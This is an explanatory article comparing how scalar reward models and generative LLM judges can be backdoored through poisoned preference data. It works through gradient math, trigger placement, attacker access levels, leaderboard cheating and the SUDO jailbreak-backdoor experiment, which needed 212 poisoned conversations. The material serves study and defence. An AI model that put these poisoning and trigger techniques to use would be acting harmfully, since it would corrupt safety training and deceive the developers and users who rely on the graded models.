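# Poisoning Scalar Reward Models and Generative Judges Compared

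## Two kinds of reward model and how each can be poisoned

A reward model grades a language model's answers. Developers use one because training a chat model takes more judgments than they can afford to collect from people. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns from their choices and then grades new answers. Training adjusts the chat model, which researchers call the policy, so that its answers earn higher grades. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, although AI models now supply some of the preference labels. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) lists two further uses: selecting data for fine-tuning, and ranking several candidate answers before a user sees one.

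A policy learns whatever the reward model rewards, including mistakes, so anyone who can tamper with the reward model's training data may be able to steer the policy or win a contest that the reward model judges. How easily this works could depend on whether the reward model outputs a number or writes a verdict in words.

*Lecture 2* of Lambert's RLHF course gives a simple example of what both kinds of reward model have to grade. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. Response A names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. Response B mentions light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff" and adds that it is "basically just physics". An annotator marks A as better, and the prompt, the two responses and the annotator's choice make up one training example.

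### A number from an added output head

A scalar reward model is a language model with an added output head that gives one number for a prompt and response. An ordinary language model ends in a layer that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The added head instead converts the model's internal state at the last token of the text into a single number. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a small linear layer of this sort as the most common design. The model scores each response separately, and the difference between two responses' scores is the reward margin. If response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 0.5, the margin is 1.5.

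A formula that R. A. Bradley and M. E. Terry published in 1952 turns the margin into a probability. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the chosen response, $y_r$ for the rejected one and $r$ for the reward:

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that an annotator prefers the chosen response. A margin of zero gives 50%, a margin of 1.5 gives about 82%, and a large negative margin gives a probability near zero. Training looks for the parameters that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair this means making the Bradley–Terry loss small:

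$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

With the scores above, the loss on the sky pair is about 0.20. If B were recorded as the winner, the same scores would give a loss of about 1.70, and training would push them towards the opposite order, whether or not that label was honest.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it. For this reason, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns against reading a single reward as the probability that an answer is correct. A scalar reward model also has no maximum score, so an attack on one has to show up as a change in the order of answers or in the margin between them.

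The formula comes from ranking competitors such as sports teams, which can meet many times. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note that annotators usually compare a given response only once. That leaves $N/2$ comparisons for $N$ responses, too few to estimate a separate score for each. The method still works because the network predicts scores from features of the text and applies what it learned from old responses to new ones. An attacker can exploit this generalisation, because a strange word that recurs in winning responses is also a feature the network can learn. Sun and colleagues assume in their derivation that annotators' errors are random and independent across comparisons. That assumption fails badly when someone falsifies labels whenever a certain word appears.

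### A verdict in words

A generative judge, also called a generative reward model, keeps the ordinary output layer and writes its verdict as text. In pairwise judging, it receives both responses and picks one. Lambert's textbook reproduces a well-known prompt from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, which has the judge write a short explanation and then a letter for the first assistant, the second, or a tie. On the sky question, the judge might write that A gives the mechanism while B is vague, then end with the letter for A.

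A pointwise judge grades one response at a time. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses whole numbers from 1 to 10, which a program extracts from the judge's text. *BadJudge* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the main study of backdoors in such judges, uses a scale from 1 to 5. Both scales have a top mark that an attacker can aim for.

The written critique is optional. *Generative Reward Models* (2024) describes a judge that gives no reasons at all: the verdict comes from comparing the probabilities of two answer labels as the next token. A variant of the same judge writes out its reasoning first. *IRPM* (2026) trains a pointwise judge that produces a critique $c$ and then a score $s$, with the probability

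$$p(c, s \mid x, y) = p(c \mid x, y)\; p(s \mid x, y, c)$$

The score depends on the critique as well as the response. Because the judge samples its critique, the same response can get a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next, whereas a scalar reward model returns the same number every time. Developers can reduce this variation by sampling many verdicts and adding them up, as Liu and colleagues do, or by making the sampling less random. The formula suggests that a backdoor could either distort the critique, and through it the score, or leave the critique sensible and corrupt only the score.

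Some systems fit neither description. Liu and colleagues use the term "semi-scalar" for models that write a critique and output a reward value. Zhong and colleagues add methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

A generative judge can be an off-the-shelf chat model with a prompt, or a model fine-tuned on graded examples. A fine-tuned judge is close to a scalar reward model, since both can be trained on the same data. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) released 40,476 human-annotated comparisons and used them to train both kinds of reward model. One bad record in such a collection could end up in the training data for either kind.

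### Poisoning, triggers and backdoors

Data poisoning means inserting or altering training examples to change what a model learns. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes it from model poisoning, in which the attacker changes the model's parameters. A trigger is the word, style or pattern that activates the planted behaviour. A backdoor is behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data and shows only when the trigger is present. For example, a reward model has a backdoor if it scores sky answers sensibly unless a certain rare word appears, in which case it scores the vague answer above the good one.

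According to NIST's taxonomy of attacks on predictive models, a backdoor attack requires control over test data as well as training data. The trigger has to appear both in the poisoned examples and later in something the model grades. A contestant on a leaderboard can easily arrange the latter by making their own chat model produce the trigger. In RLHF, the attack takes more steps. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes how a small set of examples ties a trigger phrase to a manipulated reward, after which further training embeds the phrase's effect in the chat model itself.

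If an attacker alters $k$ of $N$ training examples, the poison count is $k$ and the poison rate is $k/N$. A 1% rate corresponds to 100, 133 or 200 records in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), depending on the dataset, and would be about 405 pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference. The title of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) gives a reason to report counts. If the number of examples an attacker needs barely grows with the dataset, an attack that needs a reassuringly high rate in a small experiment would need a far lower rate in a large one.

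Attack success rate is the share of triggered test cases that produce the outcome the attacker wanted. *AutoBackdoor* (2025) defines it in roughly those terms, but each study has to decide which outcome to count. For an attacker who wants high grades, Tong and colleagues count how often the judge gives the top score. An unpoisoned judge gives top scores too, so this rate can be above zero before any attack, and the increase is more informative than the final rate. For a scalar reward model, one natural choice is the share of pairs in which the worse response gets the higher reward.

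Clean accuracy is agreement with a reference, such as human labels or another model's scores, on inputs without the trigger. Tong and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the reference and count how often its scores exactly match the judge's. This measure shows whether poisoning changed the judge's ordinary behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the judge was right before poisoning.

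### What the attacker controls

The number of examples an attack needs depends heavily on what the attacker can access. Tong and colleagues separate three levels of access, according to whether the attacker chooses the inputs, the labels and the records to poison. Their highest level covers both choosing the records and releasing the finished weights, which are worth treating separately.

| What the attacker controls | How this could come about | What it allows with the sky question | Level of access |
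|---|---|---|---|
| Text that developers later collect | Posting on sites that a crawler will visit | Writing a good answer that contains the trigger and hoping for a high grade | Minimal |
| An annotator's prompts and labels | Working as an annotator in bad faith | Putting the trigger in the vague answer and marking it as the winner | Partial |
| Which records to alter | Sabotage from inside, or a break-in | Altering only those records that teach the trigger best | Full |
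| The released weights | Publishing a corrupted model for others to download | Planting the behaviour in private before anyone else sees the model | Full |

In the first case the attacker cannot control the labels, which NIST calls "clean-label" poisoning. This route is realistic for reward models. HelpSteer3-Preference takes its prompts from ShareGPT and WildChat, two collections of real people's conversations with chatbots, so its training set includes text from strangers. But a clean-label attacker can only add the trigger to answers that already deserve their high grades. Because the quality of those answers explains the grades, the model is unlikely to learn to reward the trigger itself.

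An attacker who controls the labels does not have that handicap. For scalar models, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) swaps the chosen and rejected responses whenever the trigger appears in the prompt. How much damage one dishonest annotator can do depends on how the labels are checked. Wang and colleagues collected three to five independent annotations per comparison, kept the three that agreed best, and discarded the comparison if even those differed by more than two points. With that process, honest annotators would usually outvote a single false label. According to Tong and colleagues, the same annotator wrote the prompt and rated the two responses for HH-RLHF, an older preference dataset from Anthropic. That process relies much more on one person's honesty.

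Which records an attacker poisons matters, as well as how they are labelled. An attacker who picks at random wastes effort on answers that would have got the top grade anyway. In the setting where the attacker has full access, Tong and colleagues change only records graded below the top, so that the trigger alone explains the new grade. *Pick Your Poison* (2026), which studies how to select poison sets for language models in general, also finds that a well-chosen set works better than a random one. The number of poisoned examples matters little when the attacker releases the weights, because the attacker can use as many as needed and whoever downloads the model gets no training set to inspect.

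Poisoning corrupts the model before anyone uses it. An attacker can also leave the model unchanged and fool it during grading, for instance with a response that contains an instruction to the judge. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks on judges in this way. Only attacks during training are relevant to which kind of model is easier to poison.

### Three yardsticks

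Comparing the two kinds requires at least three measurements. The first is how many poisoned examples it takes for the trigger to work reliably. The second is how hard it is to find the backdoor by reading the training records, testing the model, reading its critiques or examining its internal states. The third is accuracy on clean inputs after poisoning, which is best compared with the same model's accuracy before poisoning. Lambert notes that generative judges tend to score lower than trained reward models on reward-modeling benchmarks, so a difference in accuracy between the two kinds may have nothing to do with poisoning.

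A model can do well on one of these and badly on another, partly because of the trigger. Hardly any honest answer contains a rare nonsense word, so a model can learn the word from few examples and still grade everything else as before. However, a simple search of the dataset for odd words might expose the attack. A trigger made of ordinary style is harder to spot in the data, but honest answers share the style, so the planted rule can affect normal grading and lower clean accuracy. Tong and colleagues describe a trade-off between stealth and effectiveness, and measure stealth by clean accuracy.

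Clean accuracy measures only part of how well an attack is concealed. High clean accuracy benefits users who never encounter the trigger, but it also helps the attacker, because a developer who tests only accuracy will see nothing wrong. Concealment could also depend on the model's design. A judge that writes critiques might be easy to poison but still easy to catch, provided a reviewer reads the critique and it shows that the grade is false, whereas a scalar reward model outputs only a number.

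The cleanest test would poison one preference dataset, train both kinds of model on it, and take all three measurements, but the evidence comes mostly from experiments on only one kind. Al Masoud and colleagues selected 45 studies on the security of judges from 863 works, and their account of training-time attacks covers one study of poisoning, *BadJudge*, and one of edits to the grading instructions. The experiments on scalar reward models use other datasets and often measure the effect on the policy as well, while *BadJudge* measures only the effect on grades. Two such experiments can therefore have the same poison rate but differ in the number of poisoned examples, the attacker's level of access and the definition of success.

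## The same preference data under two training losses

Without an experiment that poisons both kinds of model on the same data, the training losses are a sensible place to start, because they determine how strongly each example changes the model and therefore how much effect one false label can have. Calculations on a small example can support an argument about that effect, but they don't measure it in real models, because real models have billions of interacting parameters and the first step of training doesn't determine where training ends.

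### How hard a flipped label pushes

Suppose a scalar reward model gives the good sky answer, A, a score of 2.5 and the vague one, B, a score of 0.5. The reward margin $m$ is 2. The Bradley–Terry loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its slope shows how hard the example pushes on the margin:

$$\frac{dL}{dm} = -\big(1-\sigma(m)\big) = -\sigma(-m)$$

With the honest label, the push has size $\sigma(-2) \approx 0.119$. The model already ranks the pair correctly, so there is little left to learn. If an attacker flips the label, B becomes the chosen response, the margin becomes −2, and the push has size $\sigma(2) \approx 0.881$ in the opposite direction. The ratio between the two is

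$$\frac{\sigma(m)}{\sigma(-m)} = e^{m}, \qquad e^{2} \approx 7.4$$

The flipped pair therefore produces a gradient about 7.4 times as large as the same pair with its original label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives the same weighting for direct preference optimisation, a method that skips the separate reward model.

Honest labeling mistakes usually affect training less than deliberate flips do. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators err more often when two responses are close in quality. Such pairs have margins near zero, where a wrong label has a weight of about 0.5. An attacker can instead choose clear-cut pairs, where the weight is close to 1, but these records also have a higher loss. The flipped sky pair has a loss of 2.13, against 0.13 for the honest one, so a developer who sorts the data by loss might notice it.

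The attacker's advantage also shrinks as the false labels take effect. Suppose a share $p$ of otherwise identical pairs have flipped labels. The two pushes balance when

$$p\,\sigma(m) = (1-p)\,\sigma(-m), \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = \ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

With 1% of the labels flipped, the margin settles at about 4.6 and A still wins easily. The order reverses only if more than half are flipped. A trigger avoids this limit because the model can distinguish pairs that contain it from the rest. The order for those pairs then depends on the share of them that are poisoned. If the trigger word appears nowhere else in the dataset, that share is 100%, even if the attacker altered only 1% of the dataset.

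### A trigger in the prompt and a trigger in one response

Where the attacker puts the trigger makes a large difference to a scalar reward model. A toy model shows why. Let $q$ be the quality of a response, 1 for the good sky answer and 0 for the vague one, and let $t$ be 1 if the prompt contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The reward is

$$r = wq + at + ctq$$

Here $w$ is the ordinary value of quality, $a$ is a bonus for any response to a triggered prompt, and $c$ changes the value of quality when the trigger is present. Both responses answer the same prompt, so both receive the bonus $a$, and it drops out of the margin:

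$$r_A - r_B = w + ct$$

Zhao proves that the same cancellation holds for any function of the prompt alone. Flipped labels on triggered prompts therefore affect $c$, the interaction between trigger and response, but not $a$. If $w$ is 2, $c$ must fall below −2 before the vague answer scores higher.

The poisoned pairs push $w$ down just as strongly, because $w$ also contributes to their margins. Only the honest pairs counteract this. If they don't fully offset it, the model gives quality less weight even without the trigger, which is one way an attack could lower clean accuracy. An experiment that put the word SUDO in the prompts of a scalar reward model relied on this kind of interaction. A large language model mixes information from prompt and response in every layer, so it may learn the interaction easily.

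A trigger in one response is simpler. The attacker adds the word to B and marks B as the winner. If the model gives the word a bonus $b$, B's margin over A is $b - 2$. The bonus doesn't cancel, because A doesn't contain the word, so any bonus above 2 makes B score higher. The first poisoned pair updates $b$ with the full weight of 0.881. The same rule works for every prompt, whereas the interaction has to reverse the model's quality ranking.

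The cancellation also depends on how developers collect the data. Sun and colleagues find no theoretical reason to compare only responses to the same prompt. They argue that comparisons across prompts can improve labels, since the differences in quality tend to be larger and easier for annotators to judge. Such comparisons would remove the protection described above, because if only one of the two prompts contains the trigger, $a$ remains in the margin and the model can learn the bonus directly.

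### The same loss for a one-letter verdict

A pairwise judge that answers with a single letter has almost the same loss. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, show this for a judge that chooses between the tokens A and B. Before the model converts its outputs to probabilities, each token has a raw score, called a logit. With logits $Z_A$ and $Z_B$, and ignoring all other tokens, the probability of A is

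$$P(\text{A}) = \frac{e^{Z_A}}{e^{Z_A}+e^{Z_B}} = \sigma(Z_A - Z_B)$$

The difference between the logits takes the place of the reward margin. If it is 2 in favour of the honest verdict, a flipped label again produces a gradient 7.4 times as large as a correct one does. Expressing the verdict as a word therefore doesn't protect the judge at this step.

The two models compute the margin differently. A scalar model subtracts one score from another, so swapping the two responses always reverses the prediction, as Sun and colleagues note. A pairwise judge processes both responses in one text and has no such guarantee. A trigger in the prompt could therefore add a constant to $Z_A$, so that the judge favours whichever response comes first. An attacker could train this bias into the judge by always putting the false winner first.

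Developers can remove most of the benefit by shuffling the order of responses during training. To score a response, Wang, Gan and colleagues also run the judge in both orders and average the two probabilities. A judge that always picks the first response would then give every response a score of $(1+0)/2 = 0.5$. Its scores on triggered prompts would be useless, but the attacker could not use it to choose which response wins.

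The same researchers train their judge with label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain. With a smoothing factor $\epsilon$, the loss becomes

$$L = -\log\sigma(Z_A - Z_B) + \epsilon\,(Z_A - Z_B)$$

The smoothed loss is exactly the average loss over a dataset in which a share $\epsilon$ of the labels are flipped at random. They use $\epsilon = 0.1$. At a logit gap of 2, smoothing reduces the push from a correct label from 0.119 to 0.019, but the push from a flipped label only from 0.881 to 0.781. The flipped label's push therefore goes from about 7 times the correct label's to about 41 times. Smoothing keeps the judge from becoming overconfident and limits how confidently it can follow the trigger, but it does little to weaken the initial push from a deliberate flip.

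### Grades and written critiques

A pointwise judge grades one response at a time, so there is no second response to cancel a bonus. If an attacker gives the top grade to every response to a triggered prompt, the judge can learn that the trigger means a 5. In the toy model, it can learn $a$ directly. Suppose the judge gives the vague sky answer a 5 with probability 0.02. Changing the answer's label to 5 pushes the logit for that grade up with a weight of 0.98. *BadJudge* tests this kind of rule.

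| Location of the trigger | Scalar model, two responses to one prompt | Pairwise judge | Pointwise judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shared prompt | A constant bonus cancels, so the model must learn an interaction | A constant can favour the first or second position | A constant can raise the grade of every response |
| One response | A constant bonus can make that response win | The judge must find the trigger and name the response that contains it | A constant can raise that response's grade |

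This gives an attacker an advantage on pointwise judges because they grade responses one at a time, not because they output text. A model with a scalar output head could learn the same bonus if it were trained on ratings from 1 to 5 instead of preference pairs.

A written critique can dilute the effect of a false grade. In ordinary fine-tuning, the loss is often an average over all the tokens the judge should produce. If a training example has a 199-token critique followed by a one-token grade, the grade is only one of the 200 tokens in that average, so a false grade with a weight of 0.881 contributes about 0.004. By this argument, an attacker who changes only the grade would need more examples to poison a judge that writes long critiques.

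The argument has two weaknesses. First, the critique also dilutes honest grades, so a false grade still outweighs an honest one by the same factor. Second, attackers who control the critique can make it praise the vague answer for its clarity. All 200 tokens then train the judge toward the false judgment, and a top grade follows naturally from the praise. Dilution is therefore most likely to hamper attackers who can change grades but not critiques, and even then the effect depends on how the developer weights the tokens.

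### What a constant bonus can corrupt

A bonus that applies to every response to a triggered prompt doesn't change which response is best, but it can distort a leaderboard that compares average grades. Suppose two chat models would average 3.4 and 3.8 on a five-point scale without the trigger. If 30% of the weaker model's prompts contain the trigger and each of those answers gets a 5, its average rises to 3.88 and it takes first place.

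This requires the two models to receive different prompts. That could happen if the judge sees each developer's own instructions to its model, or if the leaderboard uses conversations from each company's own product. If both models answer the same triggered prompts, the stronger model's score also rises, to 4.16, and it keeps its lead. A trigger in the response avoids this problem, because only answers from the cheating developer's model contain it.

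Reinforcement learning usually compares responses to the same prompt, so a constant bonus has no effect on which of them it favours. One common method, GRPO, samples a group of responses and turns each reward $r_i$ into an advantage. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, give the formula, with $\mu$ and $s$ standing for the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{s}$$

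Adding 10 to every reward also adds 10 to the mean and leaves the standard deviation unchanged, so every advantage stays the same. The result also holds for the ideal policy in the standard formulation of RLHF, in which a penalty of strength $\beta$ keeps the policy $\pi$ close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Zhao shows that the best policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}}$$

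A bonus for the prompt multiplies the top and the bottom by the same amount.

On a scale with a maximum of 5, the bonus can also do damage by giving every sampled response a 5. Their advantages are then all zero, and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. To teach the policy to prefer bad answers, the attacker would still have to reverse the order of the responses, which again requires the interaction.

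A bonus of $b$ for a word in the response changes the ideal policy by multiplying the odds of producing that word by $e^{b/\beta}$. If $\beta = 0.1$ and the reference model uses the word in one answer in a million, a bonus of 1 raises the word's frequency to about 2%, and a bonus of 2 raises it to more than 99%.

Training can reward only the answers that the policy produces. Wang, Zhu and colleagues use 7,500 prompts for reinforcement learning. With eight answers to each, a policy would produce 60,000 answers in one pass and would probably never use the one-in-a-million word. A rare word in the response therefore seems better suited to cheating on a leaderboard. An attacker who wants to steer reinforcement learning would do better with a common stylistic feature, unless the policy has already learned to use the rare word.

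### Clean data: three comparisons

Several research groups have trained scalar reward models and generative judges on the same unpoisoned preference labels. Their results show how differently the two learn.

Wang, Gan and colleagues made the closest comparison. They trained scalar reward models and generative judges on Unified-Feedback, a large preference dataset, first using Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct as the starting model and then the smaller LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct. Their baseline judge reads both responses and answers with a letter, without writing a critique. They tested the models on 1,000 held-out comparisons from Unified-Feedback and on two benchmarks from other sources, RewardBench and HHH-Alignment. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each model ranked correctly.

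| Test set | Scalar, 8B | Generative, 8B | Scalar, 3B | Generative, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback, same source as the training data | 69.3 | 66.8 | 68.3 | 65.3 |
| RewardBench | 74.1 | 80.0 | 72.8 | 78.8 |
| HHH-Alignment | 76.0 | 80.3 | 76.1 | 77.2 |

The scalar models did better on data like their training data, and the generative judges did better elsewhere. The first finding is less certain because, with 1,000 test pairs, chance can easily shift each figure by a point or two, although the gap has the same direction at both sizes. The generative judges' lead of about six points on RewardBench, which has about 3,000 pairs, is too large to attribute to chance.

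RewardBench has its own flaws, however. According to Wang, Zeng and colleagues, who built HelpSteer3-Preference, the correct and incorrect answers to RewardBench's mathematics questions are formatted differently, so a model can tell some of them apart without checking the mathematics. GPT-4 also helped decide which answers count as correct in one of the benchmark's harder categories.

To explain the results, Wang, Gan and colleagues suggest that the Bradley–Terry loss gives such a strong signal that a capable language model overfits when it maps text straight to a reward. The judge has a harder task, with an instruction and two responses in one text, and they think this variety forces it to learn more general rules. But their derivation shows that the two losses have nearly the same form, so the difference in results more likely comes from the input format and from the judge's use of the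 original output layer instead of a new one.

A further test supports the idea that scalar models stick closely to their training data. The researchers had each model pick the best of up to 244 answers, then scored the picks with two other reward models, one trained on Unified-Feedback and one on preferences that match the test prompts. The scalar model's picks scored well under the Unified-Feedback model and less well under the other.

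The gap also depends on the training recipe. Adding a text-generation loss to the 8B scalar model raised its RewardBench accuracy from 74.1% to 77.4%, more than half the way to the judge's 80.0%. The same change lowered the 3B scalar model's accuracy from 72.8% to 71.2%.

*RRC* examines whether better ranking leads to better reinforcement learning. Wang, Zhu and colleagues trained a scalar reward model and a generative judge from LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct on the human labels in HelpSteer3, with the same number of passes, learning rate and batch size. The judge ranked responses significantly better on two benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. However, it was also trained on the annotators' written reasons, used as critiques, while the scalar model received only their choices. Some of the judge's advantage may therefore come from the extra text.

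Most of that advantage disappeared when the judge had to supply a numerical reward. The researchers used the probability of the judge's preferred letter as the reward and trained an 8B policy with GRPO. On AlpacaEval2, a chat benchmark, the policy scored 27.4% before this training, 30.5% after training with the scalar model and 31.4% after training with the judge. With 8B reward models, it scored 33.2% with the scalar model and 35.8% with the judge. They argue this is partly because the probability of the letter often collapses once the judge has written out its reasoning, which makes it a poor measure of how much better a response is.

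The policy trained with the 3B judge did better, reaching 36.4%, when the reward was the number of other sampled responses that a response beat. The choice of reward would also matter for poisoning. If a trigger raises a response's chance of winning a comparison from 45% to 55%, a probability-based reward rises by only 0.1, but a win count rises by 1 if the judge always picks the likelier winner. Counting wins can therefore magnify a weak backdoor, though it gives no extra reward to a response that would have won without the trigger.

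### A different base model, a different winner

HelpSteer3-Preference shows how easily the choice of base model can decide such a comparison. Wang, Zeng and colleagues' best scalar model scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, and their best generative judge scored 84.2%. On JudgeBench, the best scores were 73.7% and 75.1%, respectively. But the scalar models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, while the judges started from a 49B model that NVIDIA had trained to reason. For the full dataset, the researchers also report a judge that started from the same 70B model as the scalar models.

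| Model trained on all of HelpSteer3-Preference | Starting model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Generative judge | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 72.5 | 53.4 |
| Generative judge | 49B reasoning model | 82.7 | 75.1 |

When both are trained from the same starting model, the scalar version scores 6 points higher than the generative version on one benchmark and more than 15 points higher on the other. This contradicts a simple reading of *GRAM*, in which judges generalise better simply because they are generative. Training on the full dataset took 30 node-hours for the scalar model and 3,264 for the stronger judge, where a node is a machine with eight H100 chips.

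The judges in this experiment also learned in a different way. Instead of imitating a written verdict, they generated critiques and scores, and reinforcement learning rewarded them for scores close to the human labels. For a simplified judge that chooses between two verdicts, this changes the effect of a flipped label. Let $d$ be the logit gap in favour of the honest verdict. If the reward is 1 for matching the label, the expected reward is $\sigma(d)$ with an honest label and $\sigma(-d)$ with a flipped one. The two slopes have the same size:

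$$\left|\frac{d}{dd}\,\sigma(\pm d)\right| = \sigma(d)\,\sigma(-d)$$

At a gap of 2, both labels have a weight of 0.105, so the flipped label loses its 7.4-fold advantage. This is because a judge can receive the false reward only when it produces the false verdict. With this experiment's eight attempts per example, a judge that gives the false verdict 12% of the time would produce it at least once in about 64% of groups. At a rate of one in a thousand, it would do so in fewer than 1% of groups. This kind of training might therefore resist flips on clear-cut pairs, where the Bradley–Terry loss is most exposed. The dilution argument doesn't apply either, because the reward covers the whole output, including the critique.

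HelpSteer3-Preference also contains a length pattern that resembles a natural trigger. In its three English-language subsets, the preferred responses were on average 9% to 19% longer than the rejected ones, compared with 4% in the multilingual subset. Wang, Zeng and colleagues took a scalar model trained on each part and tested it on pairs of a concise correct answer and an incorrect one. When the incorrect answer was also concise, both models chose correctly about 85% of the time. When it was long, accuracy fell to 59.8% for the English model but only to 78.3% for the multilingual one. The subsets differ in other ways, but the result suggests that a mild pattern in the training data can produce a strong bias in a scalar model.

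The generative judges were not clearly better at ignoring style. RM-Bench has easy pairs, in which the better response is also longer or more heavily formatted, and hard pairs, in which the worse one is. From easy to hard pairs, accuracy fell from 89.4% to 71.9% for the scalar model trained on the full dataset, and from 91.2% to 71.2% for the reasoning-based judge. The judge's higher overall score came from mathematics and code. It led by about nine points in each, while the two models were nearly level on chat and safety. Generalising well to new subjects thus seems to be a separate ability from ignoring an irrelevant feature.

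### Two readings for poisoning

If generative judges do generalise better under some training recipes, it is unclear whether that would help the defender or the attacker.

On the optimistic reading, a judge resists the trigger because its grades depend more on what it learned about good answers before this training. Scalar models seem to fit the quirks of their training data more closely, and a poisoned link between an odd word and a high grade is one such quirk. A judge that is less accurate on familiar data but learns more general rules might not learn the trigger from a handful of examples. If so, an attacker would need more poisoned examples against a judge than against a scalar model.

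On the pessimistic reading, the judge's ability to generalise also helps the attacker, who wants the trigger to work on prompts that never appeared in the poisoned examples. A judge that uses what it learned about chemistry answers when it grades legal ones might also carry over the rule that a certain word deserves a 5. It might even respond to variants of the trigger that the attacker never used. If this reading is right, a few poisoned examples on one topic would affect the judge's grades on many others.

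Better generalisation could also indirectly reduce the number of poisoned comparisons an attacker needs, because developers would need fewer labels. Wang, Gan and colleagues first trained their full GRAM model to generate pairs of responses, which required no preference labels, and then trained it on general preferences. After 3,000 further comparisons, it judged summaries with 75.6% accuracy, close to the 77.8% of a model trained on 92,000. Thirty poisoned comparisons would be 1% of the smaller set but 0.03% of the larger one.

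The clean experiments fit both readings because none of them contains a planted trigger. An experimenter could distinguish the two by poisoning examples on a single topic, training both kinds of model from the same base, and testing the trigger on that topic and on others. If the judge resists the trigger, the trigger should work less often in the judge than in the scalar model, even on the poisoned topic. If the judge instead generalizes the trigger to other topics, the trigger should weaken less on those topics than it does in the scalar model.

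## A trigger word in the prompts of a scalar reward model

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, ran an experiment that later studies of poisoned preference data often return to. They wanted a chat model that refuses harmful requests unless the request ends with SUDO, a trigger word taken from the Unix command that runs a program with administrator rights. For this to work, the poisoned data must first reverse the reward model's ranking of harmful and harmless answers when the trigger is present, and the policy must then learn from the reversed rewards. The first step took 212 poisoned conversations, and the second took about ten times as many.

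### A dishonest annotator

The attack is modeled on how Anthropic collected its harmlessness data. An annotator wrote a prompt meant to draw out a harmful answer, received two responses from a model, and marked the less harmful one as better. In the attack, a dishonest annotator adds SUDO to the end of each prompt and marks the more harmful response as better. The attacker controls the prompts and labels but doesn't write the responses, and cannot label anything the policy produces later.

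Collecting new annotations would have cost too much, so Rando and Tramèr edited Anthropic's existing set of about 42,500 conversations. In a random share of them, they appended SUDO to the prompt and swapped the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose a user who works at a clothing store asks how to steal clothes without getting caught, and the chosen response is a refusal. Poisoning this record adds SUDO to the end of the prompt and makes the refusal the rejected response.

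Rando and Tramèr built their reward models from the versions of Meta's LLaMA-2 with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model to imitate the chosen responses, then added a linear output head and trained it with the Bradley–Terry loss. The imitation data contained the poisoned records, so the models had already seen harmful answers follow SUDO when reward training began. Rando and Tramèr write that the attack also works when the imitation data is clean, but a 2026 experiment, described below, casts doubt on that.

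### How 212 conversations reversed the ranking

Each reward model scored about 2,200 held-out pairs twice, once in their original form and once with SUDO at the end of every prompt. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the human annotator's preferred response got the higher reward. The counts between 212 and 4,253 follow from the size of the dataset.

| Poison rate | Poisoned conversations | 7B, clean | 7B, with SUDO | 13B, clean | 13B, with SUDO |
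|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
| 1% | about 425 | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | about 1,276 | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 4% | about 1,701 | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% | about 2,127 | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

The paper's introduction reports that accuracy falls from 75% to 44% at the lowest poison rate, which matches the average of the two model sizes. The results section rounds the triggered accuracy to about 40%. It also misprints the lowest rate once as 0.05%, although 212 conversations are 0.5% of the dataset.

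If the trigger merely confused the reward model, accuracy would fall to 50%, the result of guessing. Anything lower means that the model gives the higher reward to the response that people rejected more often than not. Accuracy can't fall to zero, though, because the model makes mistakes without the trigger too, and reversing a wrong ranking makes it right. Suppose a model has clean accuracy $a$ and the trigger reverses a share $f$ of its rankings, right and wrong alike. Its accuracy with the trigger is then

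$$a(1-f) + (1-a)f$$

For the 7B model with 212 poisoned conversations, $a$ is 0.745, and the observed 42.5% implies that the trigger reversed about 65% of the rankings. With 10% poison, the share is about 97%. The observed 27.2% is then only 1.3 points above the 25.9% that a complete reversal would give, so the attacker could gain very little more.

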